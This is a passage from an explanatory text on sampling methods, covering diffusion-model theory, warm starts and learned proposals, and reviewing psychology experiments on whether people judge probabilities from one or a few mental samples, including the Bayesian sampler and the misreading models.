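Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn the score rather than the probabilities or a one-step generator. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, and it points in the direction the density rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score at x is −(x − μ)/σ², which points towards the mean. Multiplying a density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the score, like the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, doesn't depend on P(D).

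To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise at many levels to real examples and has a neural network predict the noise. The best possible prediction at each level gives the score of the noisy distribution. To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the score for the current level.

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved that this procedure is accurate if the learned score is. If the score's typical error is at most about ε, the samples come from a distribution within ε of the data's distribution in total variation, after about

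L² × d / ε² steps

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions and L limits how sharply the score can change. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the data, and the distribution may have many separate peaks. At high noise levels the peaks merge, so the diffusion model can settle on one of them before they separate, and doesn't get stuck as a local random walk would.

In this bound, halving the error takes four times as many steps. *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different algorithm, for which the number of steps grows only as the cube of a logarithm as the error shrinks. If the data have 5,000 dimensions and an average squared length of 5,000, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the new bound by about 2.4, compared with 10,000 for the earlier one. However, the newer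 result uses a weaker measure of distance, which ignores very fine detail. The algorithm uses rejection sampling, which normally requires the density itself. It instead makes a random number of estimates from the score and combines them so that each candidate has the right chance of acceptance.

Both theorems assume that the agent has already learned the score, which can be the hard part. Chen and colleagues point out that learning some mixtures of bell curves is believed to be computationally infeasible, and that learning their scores must be infeasible too, because an accurate score would make sampling from them easy. As the sampler improves, a larger share of the remaining error comes from the learned score, and running more steps doesn't reduce that error.

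Learned scores are particularly weak at capturing the relative sizes of separate peaks. Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −10 and 10. Near 10, the score is almost exactly −(x − 10), whether the curve centred there contains 50% or 90% of the probability. The relative sizes affect the score mainly between the peaks, where there is little data, and at higher noise levels, where the peaks overlap.

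*Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues, 2026) studies how such errors build up. In the standard bound, the error grows with the square root of the diffusion's running time. For properties that have the same average in every peak, the paper proves a bound that hardly depends on the running time when score errors are small. Small score errors can add up to more when a property's average differs between peaks. A model trained on pictures of cats and dogs might therefore get the sharpness of the pictures right but produce too many cats, a type of mistake that researchers have observed in practice.

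### Starting with a formula and a few true samples

An agent that has a formula but no data may be unable to locate all the peaks. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2025), in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts*, cite an example with two bell curves of different widths, slightly perturbed. Any algorithm that can draw even a roughly accurate sample from every target of this type must evaluate the formula a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

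A few true samples remove this difficulty, because most of them will come from the large peaks. The agent can pick one at random and run a Markov chain from there, and the chain only has to mix within its own peak. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, proved that this works for mixtures of single-peaked distributions, even with a score estimated from data. Their proof required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of peaks.

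Koehler, Lee and Vuong (2024), in *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization*, reduced the number of samples needed to about k/ε² for k parts and an error of ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This is nearly the best possible, because learning the weights of the k parts alone takes about k/ε² samples. In the example of the lost phone, 100 records of where the phone was before would give the split between home and office to within about 4 percentage points on average. If home is a large house with thousands of hiding places, the chain can explore them without more records, so the number of records needed doesn't depend on how complicated each part is, although the number of steps does.

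Less information can also be enough. Lee and Santana-Gijzen assume the agent has one starting point in each peak, perhaps from running an optimiser several times, but doesn't know how much probability each peak contains. Their algorithm first concentrates the target around the starting points until the peaks look alike, which makes jumping between them easy. It then gradually relaxes the distribution back to the true target, using Monte Carlo estimates to keep the peaks in balance. The number of steps grows only polynomially with problem size, provided the sampler mixes quickly within each peak and each peak has a substantial share of its probability near its starting point.

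A good start helps even when the distribution has only one peak. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log-density to propose long moves. *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) compares its running times in d dimensions, which grow as d^(1/4) from a good start and at least as d^(1/2) from a bad one. In 10,000 dimensions, these rates differ by a factor of at least 10. The agent can find a good start with a faster, slightly biased method, because the second phase will remove the bias.

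### Learned proposals

An agent can learn a proposal distribution instead of starting points, usually by training a neural network. Training takes time, but afterwards each proposal is quick and independent of the last. If the agent also has a formula for the target distribution, it can correct the network's errors with importance weights or Metropolis-Hastings steps.

The proposal doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a local random walk. The chain in the phone example needs about 2,000 steps for each independent sample. Suppose a network proposes home 98% of the time, the road 1% and the office 1%, although home and office are equally likely. A Metropolis-Hastings chain with these proposals needs only about 100 steps for each independent sample. But if the network never proposes the office, the chain will never go there, and reweighting the samples can't correct for its absence.

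This failure is hard to avoid when the network has no true samples to learn from. If it trains on the output of a chain that was stuck at home, it will learn that the phone is always at home. In *No Trick, No Treat*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) tested several neural samplers that learn from a formula alone. Nearly all the successful ones had the gradient of the target's log-density built in, and without it most failed to cover even a simple target. As a strong alternative, they suggest running parallel tempering, an MCMC method that runs chains at several temperatures, and then training a generative model on the results. The network can then draw further samples with little compute, but MCMC still has to find the peaks.

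### Learning to infer

A proposal learned for one target is of little use when new evidence changes the posterior. Amortised inference means learning a direct mapping from evidence to answers, so that the agent does not repeat the inference for each question. The agent can use a simulator to produce thousands of cases, each with a hidden state (rain or dry) and some evidence (the colour of the sky, the wind, the pressure), and train a network to predict the state from the evidence without writing down a formula. With enough cases and a large enough network, the predictions approach the posterior probabilities.

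Training a network on simulated cases saves computation only if it will answer enough questions. If training takes 10 million cases, MCMC takes 10,000 steps per question, and a step takes as much computation as a case, then training saves computation after about 1,000 questions. The network's answers are also less reliable for unusual evidence. Evidence with a probability of 1 in a million will appear only about ten times in the training set, so the network will have to extrapolate from more common cases.

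Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, argue that people do something similar, and that this explains two errors that seem to contradict each other. People give too little weight to the prior in some experiments (base-rate neglect) and too little weight to the evidence in others (conservatism). Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people have a learned mapping with limited capacity, which is most accurate for the kinds of question they meet most often.

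In an extreme case, someone might have practised only on problems where both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. They could answer all of these correctly without learning to use the prior. If a quarter of days are rainy, and a dark sky is seven times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one, the probability of rain given a dark sky is 0.7. This person would ignore how rare rainy days are and answer 7/8 (0.875). Someone who had practised only on problems with useless evidence would ignore the dark sky and answer 0.25.

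Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by varying which questions people practised on, and could shift them towards one error or the other. This is good evidence that people's inferences adapt to familiar questions, which we would not expect if people treated every question alike. The result doesn't show whether people also draw samples. Someone could use a learned mapping to make a first guess and then improve it by sampling, and Dasgupta and colleagues discuss how the two accounts might fit together.

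### Answers for each starting point

| What the agent has | Must it learn the distribution first? |
|---|---|
| A formula, up to a constant | No, but sampling may take too long if the target has separate peaks or encodes a hard puzzle |
| A simulator | No, but samples that fit rare evidence may take many runs |
| Only data, and it needs slightly more | Usually not: for k outcomes, about √k draws are enough to add one, but the extra point contains no new information |
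| Only data, and it needs unlimited fresh samples | Yes, but a generator or an accurate score is enough, without the probabilities |
| A formula and a few true samples | No, if a chain mixes quickly within each peak; the samples show where the large peaks are and roughly how large |
| A simulator and many similar questions | No, but learning to infer saves work, at the price of errors on unfamiliar questions |

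## Experiments in which people answer as if from one or two samples

In several kinds of experiment, a group's average answer follows Bayes' rule much more closely than its members' individual answers do. This is the main evidence that people draw samples.

### One rule per person

In a category-learning experiment, participants study examples of two categories, A and B, and then sort new items. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues treated this as inference about logical rules, such as "large and red, or striped". Their model gives every possible rule a posterior probability and adds up the probabilities of the rules that would put an item in A. According to Vul and colleagues, this total almost perfectly predicts the proportion of people who put the item in A.

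But a group can produce the right proportions in different ways. Suppose two equally probable rules remain, one that puts all seven test items in A and one that puts them all in B. If participants weighed both rules and guessed afresh for each item, only 1 in 64 would put all seven in the same category. If each participant picked one rule and kept to it, all of them would. Either way, about half the group would choose A for any given item.

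We can tell these apart by looking at each person's answers to all seven items together. Goodman and colleagues did this for more than 100 people from a 1994 experiment by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley. Assuming that each person averaged over all the rules predicted the individual patterns poorly, even with an allowance for random slips. The patterns were what we would expect if each person used one or a few rules and more people used the more probable rules.

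This is good evidence against the idea that people work out the whole posterior and then make a separate random error on each item. It is weaker evidence for sampling. Sampling implies that the same person might have settled on a different rule on another day, but each person learned the categories only once. People would also end up with different rules, without any random draws, if some always noticed colour first and others always noticed size first.

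### Cakes, films and pharaohs

In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. They also asked about film takings, film lengths, poems, life spans, the reigns of pharaohs and careers in the US House of Representatives. The median answers closely matched those of a Bayesian reasoner who knows the real distribution of each quantity.

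Suppose a quarter of cakes take 30 minutes to bake, half take 60 and a quarter take 90. A cake that has been baking for 45 minutes can't be a 30-minute cake. The model assumes that the cake is observed at a random moment in its baking, so the likelihood is 1/60 for a 60-minute cake and 1/90 for a 90-minute one. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If everyone answers with the posterior median, they all say 60. If everyone instead answers with one sample from the posterior, a quarter of them say 90, but the group's median is still 60.

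The spread of the answers suggests that people do something like the second. Vul and colleagues compared the whole distribution of answers with the posterior, not just the medians, and found a close match overall. (Guesses about life spans were more tightly bunched than the posterior.)

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed in 2008 that a much simpler model also fits the data. In their model, each person remembers the baking times of a few cakes and answers with the shortest one that is still possible, given how long the current cake has been in the oven. If all the remembered times are too short, the person adds a fixed percentage to the time so far. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) reported in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that this model fitted the data better than the Bayesian one when each person remembered two cakes.

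The example shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. Of every 16 people who remember two random cakes, on average 12 remember at least one 60-minute cake and say 60. Three say 90, and one remembers only 30-minute cakes and has to guess. Sampling from the posterior would give 12 answers of 60 and 4 of 90. Choosing the shortest possible time has nearly the same effect as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which also favours shorter times.

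### Does each person know the distribution?

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei concluded that people may be wise as a crowd without being wise individually. In their model, nobody knows how baking times vary, and the real distribution appears only in the pooled answers. They therefore regarded reasoning from two instances as a different theory from Bayesian inference rather than a rough version of it.

Vul and colleagues replied that someone who knows the whole distribution should often use only one or two samples anyway, because further samples take time and improve the decision little. This deals with the complaint that two samples are too few to be rational, but it doesn't show that people have the right distribution to sample from. Someone who remembers only two cakes can give the same answer to a single question, so an experimenter has to ask the same person repeatedly to find out whether that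 person knows the distribution.

Lewandowsky and colleagues used a method called iterated learning, in which each answer determines the next question. If a participant says a cake will take 60 minutes, the computer picks a random time between 0 and 60 minutes and later asks about a cake that has been baking for that long. If the participant samples from the posterior, this is Gibbs sampling, with the computer redrawing the time so far and the participant redrawing the total. In the long run, the participant's answers then follow the prior, which in the example means saying 30 minutes a quarter of the time, 60 half the time and 90 a quarter of the time.

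A person who remembers only a 60-minute cake and a 90-minute cake would keep answering 60 minutes after giving that answer once, because every later question would be about a time of 60 minutes or less. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that their participants' answers contradicted the two-instance model and fitted Bayesian inference from the appropriate priors.

So people seem to know more than two instances of each quantity, though they may still use only two at a time. Someone who recalled a new pair of cakes from a large store of memories for each question would not get stuck and would behave much like someone sampling from the posterior. If people do this, the disagreement with Mozer, Pashler and Homaei is mostly about terminology.

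People can learn such distributions without trying. In *One and known*, Singhal, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2021) had 76 participants check the arithmetic on 20 bills from cheap and expensive restaurants, with three prices on each bill. In a surprise test, participants then rated how likely each of 40 prices was to come from an expensive restaurant. For participants who had seen the least variable prices, a model based on recalling just one or two prices per category explained more than 60% of the variance in the ratings. With more variable prices, the fit kept improving as the number of recalled prices increased.

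Singhal and colleagues suggest that people recall more examples when the categories are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but a model's fit is only indirect evidence of what people recalled. When the models used the same settings for all participants, a model in which people recall only the average price in each category fitted nearly as well as one in which they recall eight prices. They also cite a less encouraging experiment, in which people saw 180 locations drawn from a distribution with two peaks and then reproduced the distribution more or less at random.

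### Two guesses are better than one

If people answer by sampling, a second guess should differ from the first, and the average of the two should be more accurate. Averaging reduces random scatter but not bias, so averaging two independent guesses halves the expected squared error if the guesses are unbiased and hardly helps if they are heavily biased.

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After answering all eight, 255 people unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer to each. Another 173 gave their second answers three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, and the gain over the first answer was larger after the delay.

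Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment using a plan they had registered in advance. Of their students in Leuven, 471 guessed again at once and 140 after three weeks. As in the original study, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess in both groups. The effect of the delay was less clear. It significantly increased the gain over the first guess but not the second in the original study, and over the second but not the first in the replication.

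There is much more data from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a giant champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from three yearly contests. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. The table gives the reduction in squared error from averaging two guesses, compared with the mean squared error of the two (for the casino, on a logarithmic scale):

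| Experiment | Second guess at once | Second guess after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | 15% | 22% (three weeks) |
| Steegen and colleagues | 10% | 16% (three weeks) |
| Van Dolder and van den Assem | 16–18% | about 30% (over five weeks) |

By this measure, delay helped in all three. But casino visitors chose when to guess again and could talk to each other in the meantime.

Independent, unbiased guesses would have given 50%. A second guess from the same person was much less useful than a guess from a stranger, though the two would have been equally useful if every visitor had drawn each guess from one shared distribution. After removing the effects of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would be less accurate, on average, than averaging single guesses from two people. They calculated that lasting differences between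 people had about twice the variance of the random scatter in one person's guesses. Among people whose guesses were typically more than six days apart, lasting differences still made up nearly 60% of the total variance.

Second guesses are not always fresh draws from the same distribution as the first. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) gives an example of someone who considers their first guess the best they can do, then moves up or down at random because the experimenter insists on a different answer. The average of the two guesses would beat the first only 44% of the time, compared with 64% if the person drew again from the original distribution.

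In nine studies with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons had participants guess each answer twice and asked some of them, just before the second guess, whether the first was too high or too low. Those who were asked were more likely than the others to make a second guess that was more extreme than the first, in the same direction. For most questions this reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes it removed or reversed it. For questions with extreme answers it increased the benefit. The idea that people simply sample twice doesn't predict that one extra question would matter so much.

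The benefit of averaging shows only that people's guesses contain random errors that partly cancel. Those errors could come from sampling a posterior, but misreading a scale or recalling a number badly would produce the same benefit.

### Children guess the colour of a block

Repeated guesses are more informative if new evidence arrives between them. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) studied preschool children and adults. In one task, a red block sets off a machine on five tries out of six, a green block on three and a blue block on one. The experimenter then tries a block that has lost its colour and, as the evidence accumulates, keeps asking which colour it was.

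Suppose the three colours are equally likely at first and the block sets off the machine. The posterior probabilities are then 5/9 for red, 3/9 for green and 1/9 for blue. Someone who draws a new sample each time would now say red 56% of the time, whatever they had said before.

Bonawitz and colleagues propose that people save effort by keeping their current guess while it fits the evidence and drawing a new one only when it doesn't. When the evidence is uncertain, one such rule is to keep the guess with a probability equal to its likelihood (5/6 for red, 3/6 for green and 1/6 for blue) and otherwise draw a new one from the posterior. Under this rule, someone who had said red would say it again 93% of the time.

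The group still follows Bayes' rule exactly. A third of its members start with red and 5/6 of them keep it, which is 5/18 of the group. Half of the group draws again, and 5/9 of those draw red, which adds another 5/18. The total is 5/9, the posterior probability of red.

Bonawitz and colleagues report that both children's and adults' answers were consistent with this kind of rule. However, in another task, about which blocks make others light up, the researchers estimated the prior from the participants' own first guesses, so only the later changes test the theory. People may also stick to an answer simply because they dislike changing their minds. But if the rule is right, several answers in a row can rest on a single sample, so experimenters can't infer the number of samples from the number of answers.

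### More money, more samples

Psychologists have studied probability matching for decades with a simple task. A participant predicts which of two lights will come on next, and one of them comes on 70% of the time. Many people choose that light on only about 70% of trials, as they would if they based each prediction on one sample.

If people choose how many samples to take, they should take more when there is more to gain. Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 studies from a review that Vulkan published in 2000. They measured each study's stakes as the money a participant would lose per trial by matching instead of always choosing the likelier option. For example, suppose one of two lights comes on in 70% of trials and a correct guess earns one cent. Matching is right 58% of the time and always guessing the likelier light is right 70% of the time, so matching loses 0.12 cents per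 trial.

They then worked out how many samples would explain the participants' choices, assuming that people sample until one option leads by a set number. Choosing the 70% light on 70% of trials corresponds to one sample. Choosing it on 84% of trials corresponds to waiting for a lead of two, which takes about 3.4 samples on average. The logarithm of the stakes and the logarithm of the number of samples correlated at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

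The wide interval is one reason for caution, and another is that the studies differed in many ways besides money. Both calculations also use the probability of the more likely option, and that probability could produce some of the correlation by itself. Vul and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in which people moved towards always choosing the more likely option when they had more training and reward. This result supports the prediction, though people would presumably concentrate harder for more money whether or not they think by sampling.

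### Other ways to get the same answers

Someone who knows the whole posterior could still choose noisily, picking each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability. A single choice would not distinguish this person from someone who draws one sample. The category experiment helps because it links several answers from the same person. Separate noise on each answer would break up the patterns that a single rule produces, but the experiment found those patterns.

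**A search for patterns.** The lights come on in random order, but participants may think there is a hidden pattern and try out sequences. Any plausible sequence must include the likelier light about 70% of the time, so these participants would match probabilities without sampling from a posterior. More training might teach them that there is no pattern. This is a serious problem for treating the 25 studies of probability matching as evidence of sampling, but it matters little for a single guess about a cake.

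A group can look well informed because its members have different fixed biases that cancel. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford found that when people estimated a probability that changed over time, their estimates seemed unbiased on average, but the average concealed individual biases. The casino contests show the same thing on a large scale. An analyst who treats all the disagreement in a group as sampling noise will underestimate how many samples each person used.

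Vul and colleagues asked people for several guesses at the price of products such as diamond rings and snowboards, and compared the guesses with online prices. One person's guesses varied much less than the online prices did, while the differences between people were closer to the real variation. These results are consistent with at least two explanations. Each person may have had a narrow and mistaken idea of what the product sells for, or they may have sampled one price and kept reusing it.

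Vul and colleagues favour the reuse of samples as the explanation, for three reasons from other experiments. Two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time passes between them. Hourihan and Benjamin found in 2010 that the guesses are also less alike in people with poorer working memory, presumably because those people are less able to remember their first guess. In a visual task that prevented people from reusing samples, successive guesses looked like independent draws from the same distribution.

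Reuse probably explains only part of the similarity. In the casino contests, the correlation between a visitor's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when they made both at once to about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. Forgetting would explain the fall, but the remaining correlation suggests that people also had lasting biases, unless many of them remembered or wrote down their first guess.

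In *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*, Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how many objects they saw. Making one person's estimates less dependent on each other made the average of those estimates more accurate, as one would expect if people partly reuse their earlier samples.

### Perception, movement and graded judgements

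Vul and colleagues' evidence that people rely on a few samples comes mostly from deliberate judgements about what is likely to be true, and they don't claim that people always do so. In basic perception and movement, people often come much closer to optimal Bayesian performance, for instance when they combine several cues to the same quantity.

One possible reason is that the visual system could draw a sample in a few milliseconds, which would make many samples worth the time. Another is that groups of neurons might represent a distribution directly, without sampling from it. However, the difference isn't simply between seeing and thinking. Vul and colleagues also cite experiments on visual attention in which people's repeated guesses about what they had just seen had independent errors, as separate samples would.

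Graded judgements are another exception. When people say how similar two things are, or how likely it is that one thing causes another, they seem to use much more of the posterior. People can say that rain is 70% likely, an answer they could not get from a single sample of rain or no rain. But they need not have drawn many samples. A participant in the restaurant experiment who recalled one low price and one high price could compare a new price with both and give an answer anywhere in between.

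## How many samples lie behind a probability judgement

Someone who judges the chance of rain by imagining three mornings can only get 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Yet people use the whole scale, and on average they give unlikely events probabilities that are too high and likely events probabilities that are too low, which psychologists call conservatism. Plain sampling would not produce this bias, because the fraction of hits in a sample is right on average. Two models of probability judgement add a step to explain the bias, and a test that separates them also gives an estimate of how many samples people use.

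### Misread samples

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people recall past instances, count those in which the event happened, and divide by the total, but misread each instance with a small probability d. A rainy day then counts as dry with probability d, and a dry day counts as rainy with the same probability. If the true fraction of rainy days is p, a recalled day counts as rainy with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d, so

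average judgement = (1 − 2d) × p + d

Suppose it rains on 2 days out of 100 and d is 0.1. The person misreads about 10 of the 98 dry days as rainy and rarely misreads either rainy day as dry, so on average they judge the probability of rain to be nearly 12%. Misreading raises the judged probability of rare events because they have so many non-occurrences to misread, and it lowers that of very common events, where most of the misread cases are occurrences.

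### Imaginary hits and misses

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) models people as reading every sample correctly but adjusting the resulting fraction afterwards. The adjustment makes sense because fractions from small samples are too extreme. For example, someone who has lost the lottery every week for years has a winning fraction of zero, but does not conclude that winning is impossible.

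The adjustment is an application of Bayes' rule. The person starts with a prior over what the probability might be, updates it with the samples, and reports the mean of the posterior. For the family of priors that Zhu and colleagues use, this amounts to adding b imaginary hits and b imaginary misses to the real ones. After S hits in N samples,

judgement = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

If b is 1, every probability is equally likely beforehand, and the formula is Laplace's rule of succession. If b is below 1, the person expects most events to be either very likely or very unlikely. Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic value of b from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and what numbers people attach to them. The best fit was b = 0.27.

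Suppose all three of a person's samples are hits. The raw fraction is 1. With b = 1 the judgement is 4/5, or 0.8, and with b = 0.27 it is 3.27/3.54, or 0.92. If the prior describes the world correctly, the adjustment multiplies the average squared error by N/(N + 2b). For three samples, this reduces the error by 40% with b = 1 and by 15% with b = 0.27.

### Why the averages match

The formula for the Bayesian sampler can also be written as

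judgement = (1 − 2d) × S/N + d, where d = b/(N + 2b)

Since S/N is p on average, the average judgement is (1 − 2d) × p + d, the same as in the misreading model. But d is an error rate in Costello and Watts's model, while in Zhu and colleagues' model it is the strength of an adjustment, which weakens as the number of samples grows.

The individual answers differ too. With N = 3 and b = 1, d is 0.2. A person whose three samples are all hits always answers 0.8 if they follow the Bayesian sampler. If they instead misread samples at a rate of 0.2, their answers still average 0.8, but they answer 1 about 51% of the time, 2/3 about 38%, 1/3 about 10% and 0 about 1%.

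Both models explain why people's probabilities for the parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole. Each of the n parts gains d, while the whole gains it only once, so the excess is (n − 1) × d. If d is 0.05 and someone judges the probability of four causes of death separately, their answers will total 0.15 more than their answer for the four together.

The bias cancels out in other combinations. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), and in the misreading model d biases both sides equally. Costello and Watts found in two experiments that people's judgements satisfied this equation closely on average, even though the separate judgements were biased. They argue that this is hard to explain if people use an unrelated rule of thumb for each judgement.

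The models' average predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the probability that an icy day is also frosty. In the misreading model, people count the icy days and the days that are both icy and frosty, misreading some of each, then divide the second count by the first. In the Bayesian sampler, they sample icy days directly. Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of 59 people in one experiment and 52 of 84 in another. But the researchers note that a misreading model in which people also sampled icy days directly would make the same predictions.

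### The conjunction fallacy

Someone commits the conjunction fallacy if they judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. For example, they might think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Sampling alone produces some of these errors. Suppose 10% of days are icy and 8% are both icy and frosty, and a person judges each probability from a separate sample of three days. They will count more "icy and frosty" days than "icy" days 17% of the time, and fewer 22% of the time. Sampling therefore produces the right order more often than the wrong one, whereas in some experiments people give the wrong order more often.

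Both models can explain those experiments only by assuming that people find conjunctions harder. In the misreading model, people misread conjunctions more often. In the Bayesian sampler, checking two things takes longer, so people draw fewer samples and adjust more. With b = 0.3, the average judgement is 13.6% for "icy" with six samples and 15% for "icy and frosty" with three. The assumption that conjunctions are harder has some independent support, because people's answers about them also vary more from one occasion to the next. Both models predict few fallacies when the conjunction is much less likely than its parts, which matches experiments.

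Both accounts have more trouble explaining why people commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose the likelier of two descriptions than when they give a number for each. Someone comparing two descriptions could check both against the same samples. Since every icy and frosty day is an icy day, they would never judge "icy and frosty" likelier than "icy". Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only their tallies, not the samples, and that they draw more samples when they have to give a number.

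### A test based on the scatter of repeated answers

N can't be estimated from average judgements, because N and b affect them only through d. But Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* that N can be estimated from the scatter of repeated answers. Suppose a person answers the same question many times, drawing N new samples each time, and let m be the mean of the answers.

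In the misreading model, the errors happen before the person counts, so each sample counts as a hit with probability m. The variance of a fraction based on N independent samples is then

variance = m(1 − m)/N

In the Bayesian sampler, the fraction S/N has variance p(1 − p)/N. The person then multiplies the fraction by (1 − 2d), which multiplies the variance by (1 − 2d)², and adds d, which leaves the variance unchanged:

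variance = (1 − 2d)² × p(1 − p)/N

An experimenter doesn't know p, the probability in the person's mind, but can replace it with m. Since m = (1 − 2d)p + d and 1 − m = (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d, multiplying the two gives

m(1 − m) = (1 − 2d)² × p(1 − p) + d(1 − d)

and therefore

variance = m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N

Under both models, the variance plotted against m(1 − m) is a straight line with slope 1/N. The line passes through the origin in the misreading model and has a negative intercept, −d(1 − d)/N, in the Bayesian sampler.

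An event that never happens in anyone's samples shows why. With N = 3 and b = 1, a person who follows the Bayesian sampler answers 0.2 every time, so the variance is zero although the mean is not. A person who misreads each sample with probability 0.2 also averages 0.2, but their answers have a standard deviation of 0.23.

Few other explanations predict a negative intercept. Typing mistakes and misunderstood questions add variance, which pushes the intercept up. If people applied a fixed rule and added the same amount of random error to every answer, the line would be roughly flat, with a positive intercept. Costello and Watts's original model also implies a flat line, because in it people go through their entire memory and misreading is the only source of scatter. Sundh and colleagues tested a version in which people draw N instances at random.

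### Four experiments

Sundh and colleagues applied the test to the two experiments by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater and to two new ones. In the first three, participants judged the probability of weather such as "cold and rainy" on a random day in England. In the fourth, they judged future events such as an early British general election. Everyone answered each question three times.

| Experiment | People | Slope | Intercept | N | b |
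|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weather) | 59 | 0.372 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 (weather) | 84 | 0.150 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 (weather) | 69 | 0.324 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 (future events) | 111 | 0.156 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

The answers behind these figures vary widely. According to the fitted line for the first experiment, a person's answers to a question typically vary by 26 percentage points when they average 50%. In the second experiment the figure is 17 points.

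All four intercepts were negative, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The values of b are also close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had derived from ordinary language, independently of these experiments. The evidence for individuals is weaker. Only 76 of the 323 participants had an intercept significantly below zero, though with three answers per question the test would miss many people who did adjust.

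The result shows that people adjust their answers after counting. It doesn't rule out that they may also misread some samples, because misreading moves points along the line without shifting the line itself. The model doesn't explain why people would use more than twice as many samples in the second experiment as in the first.

These values of N are close to or somewhat above the one to three samples that Vul and colleagues calculated to be best for a typical experiment. Sundh and colleagues also cite research in which people who had to make a decision came up with 3.6 relevant thoughts on average.

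### Why an earlier method gave larger numbers

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had estimated N from the same two weather experiments with a different method, and got medians of 10 and 48. For each person, they looked for the parameters whose predicted answers were closest to the actual answers, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each bit of probability moved times the distance it moves along the scale.

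This measure favours large samples. With three samples and b = 1, a person can only answer 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. People also answer 5%, 50% and 75%, perhaps because they round or adjust their answers in ways the model leaves out. The distance counts each of these answers as an error, and adding samples reduces the error by filling the gaps between the possible answers. Rounding can also favour large samples by making a person's repeated answers identical, as if they rested on a great many samples.

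Sundh and colleagues tested both methods on 100 simulated participants who used between 1 and 250 samples. The earlier method overestimated the number of samples by 20 on average, and the regression by 0.8. But the regression was off by about 7 for a typical simulated participant, so it is better at describing a group than a single person.

The regression may have biases of its own. Any other scatter that is greatest in the middle of the scale would look like sampling noise and make the estimate of N too low. If people partly remember their earlier answers, or reuse the samples behind them, their answers will vary less and the estimate will be too high.

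### Samples that depend on each other

The formula for the variance assumes independent samples. If each sample resembles the last, N is an effective sample size, and the person may have drawn more than N samples. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive samples, for instance, about nine samples give as precise an average as three independent ones. If the person instead avoids repeating samples, the average varies less than with independent samples, and the person may have drawn fewer than N.

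*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) argues that mental samples usually resemble the ones before them. One reason is that to draw independent samples, a mind would have to know, at least implicitly, the probability of every hypothesis, and sampling is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A random walk such as Metropolis-Hastings doesn't need it, but its samples are correlated.

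The other reason is how people behave. When people list animals, they tend to name related ones together. When they call out heights at random, successive heights are closer together than chance would produce. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. Their errors depended on errors made long before, as well as on the previous one. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were very large, and large changes tended to follow other large changes.

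To reproduce these patterns, the model uses parallel tempering, with several random walks that sometimes swap places. The swaps produce the occasional large jumps.

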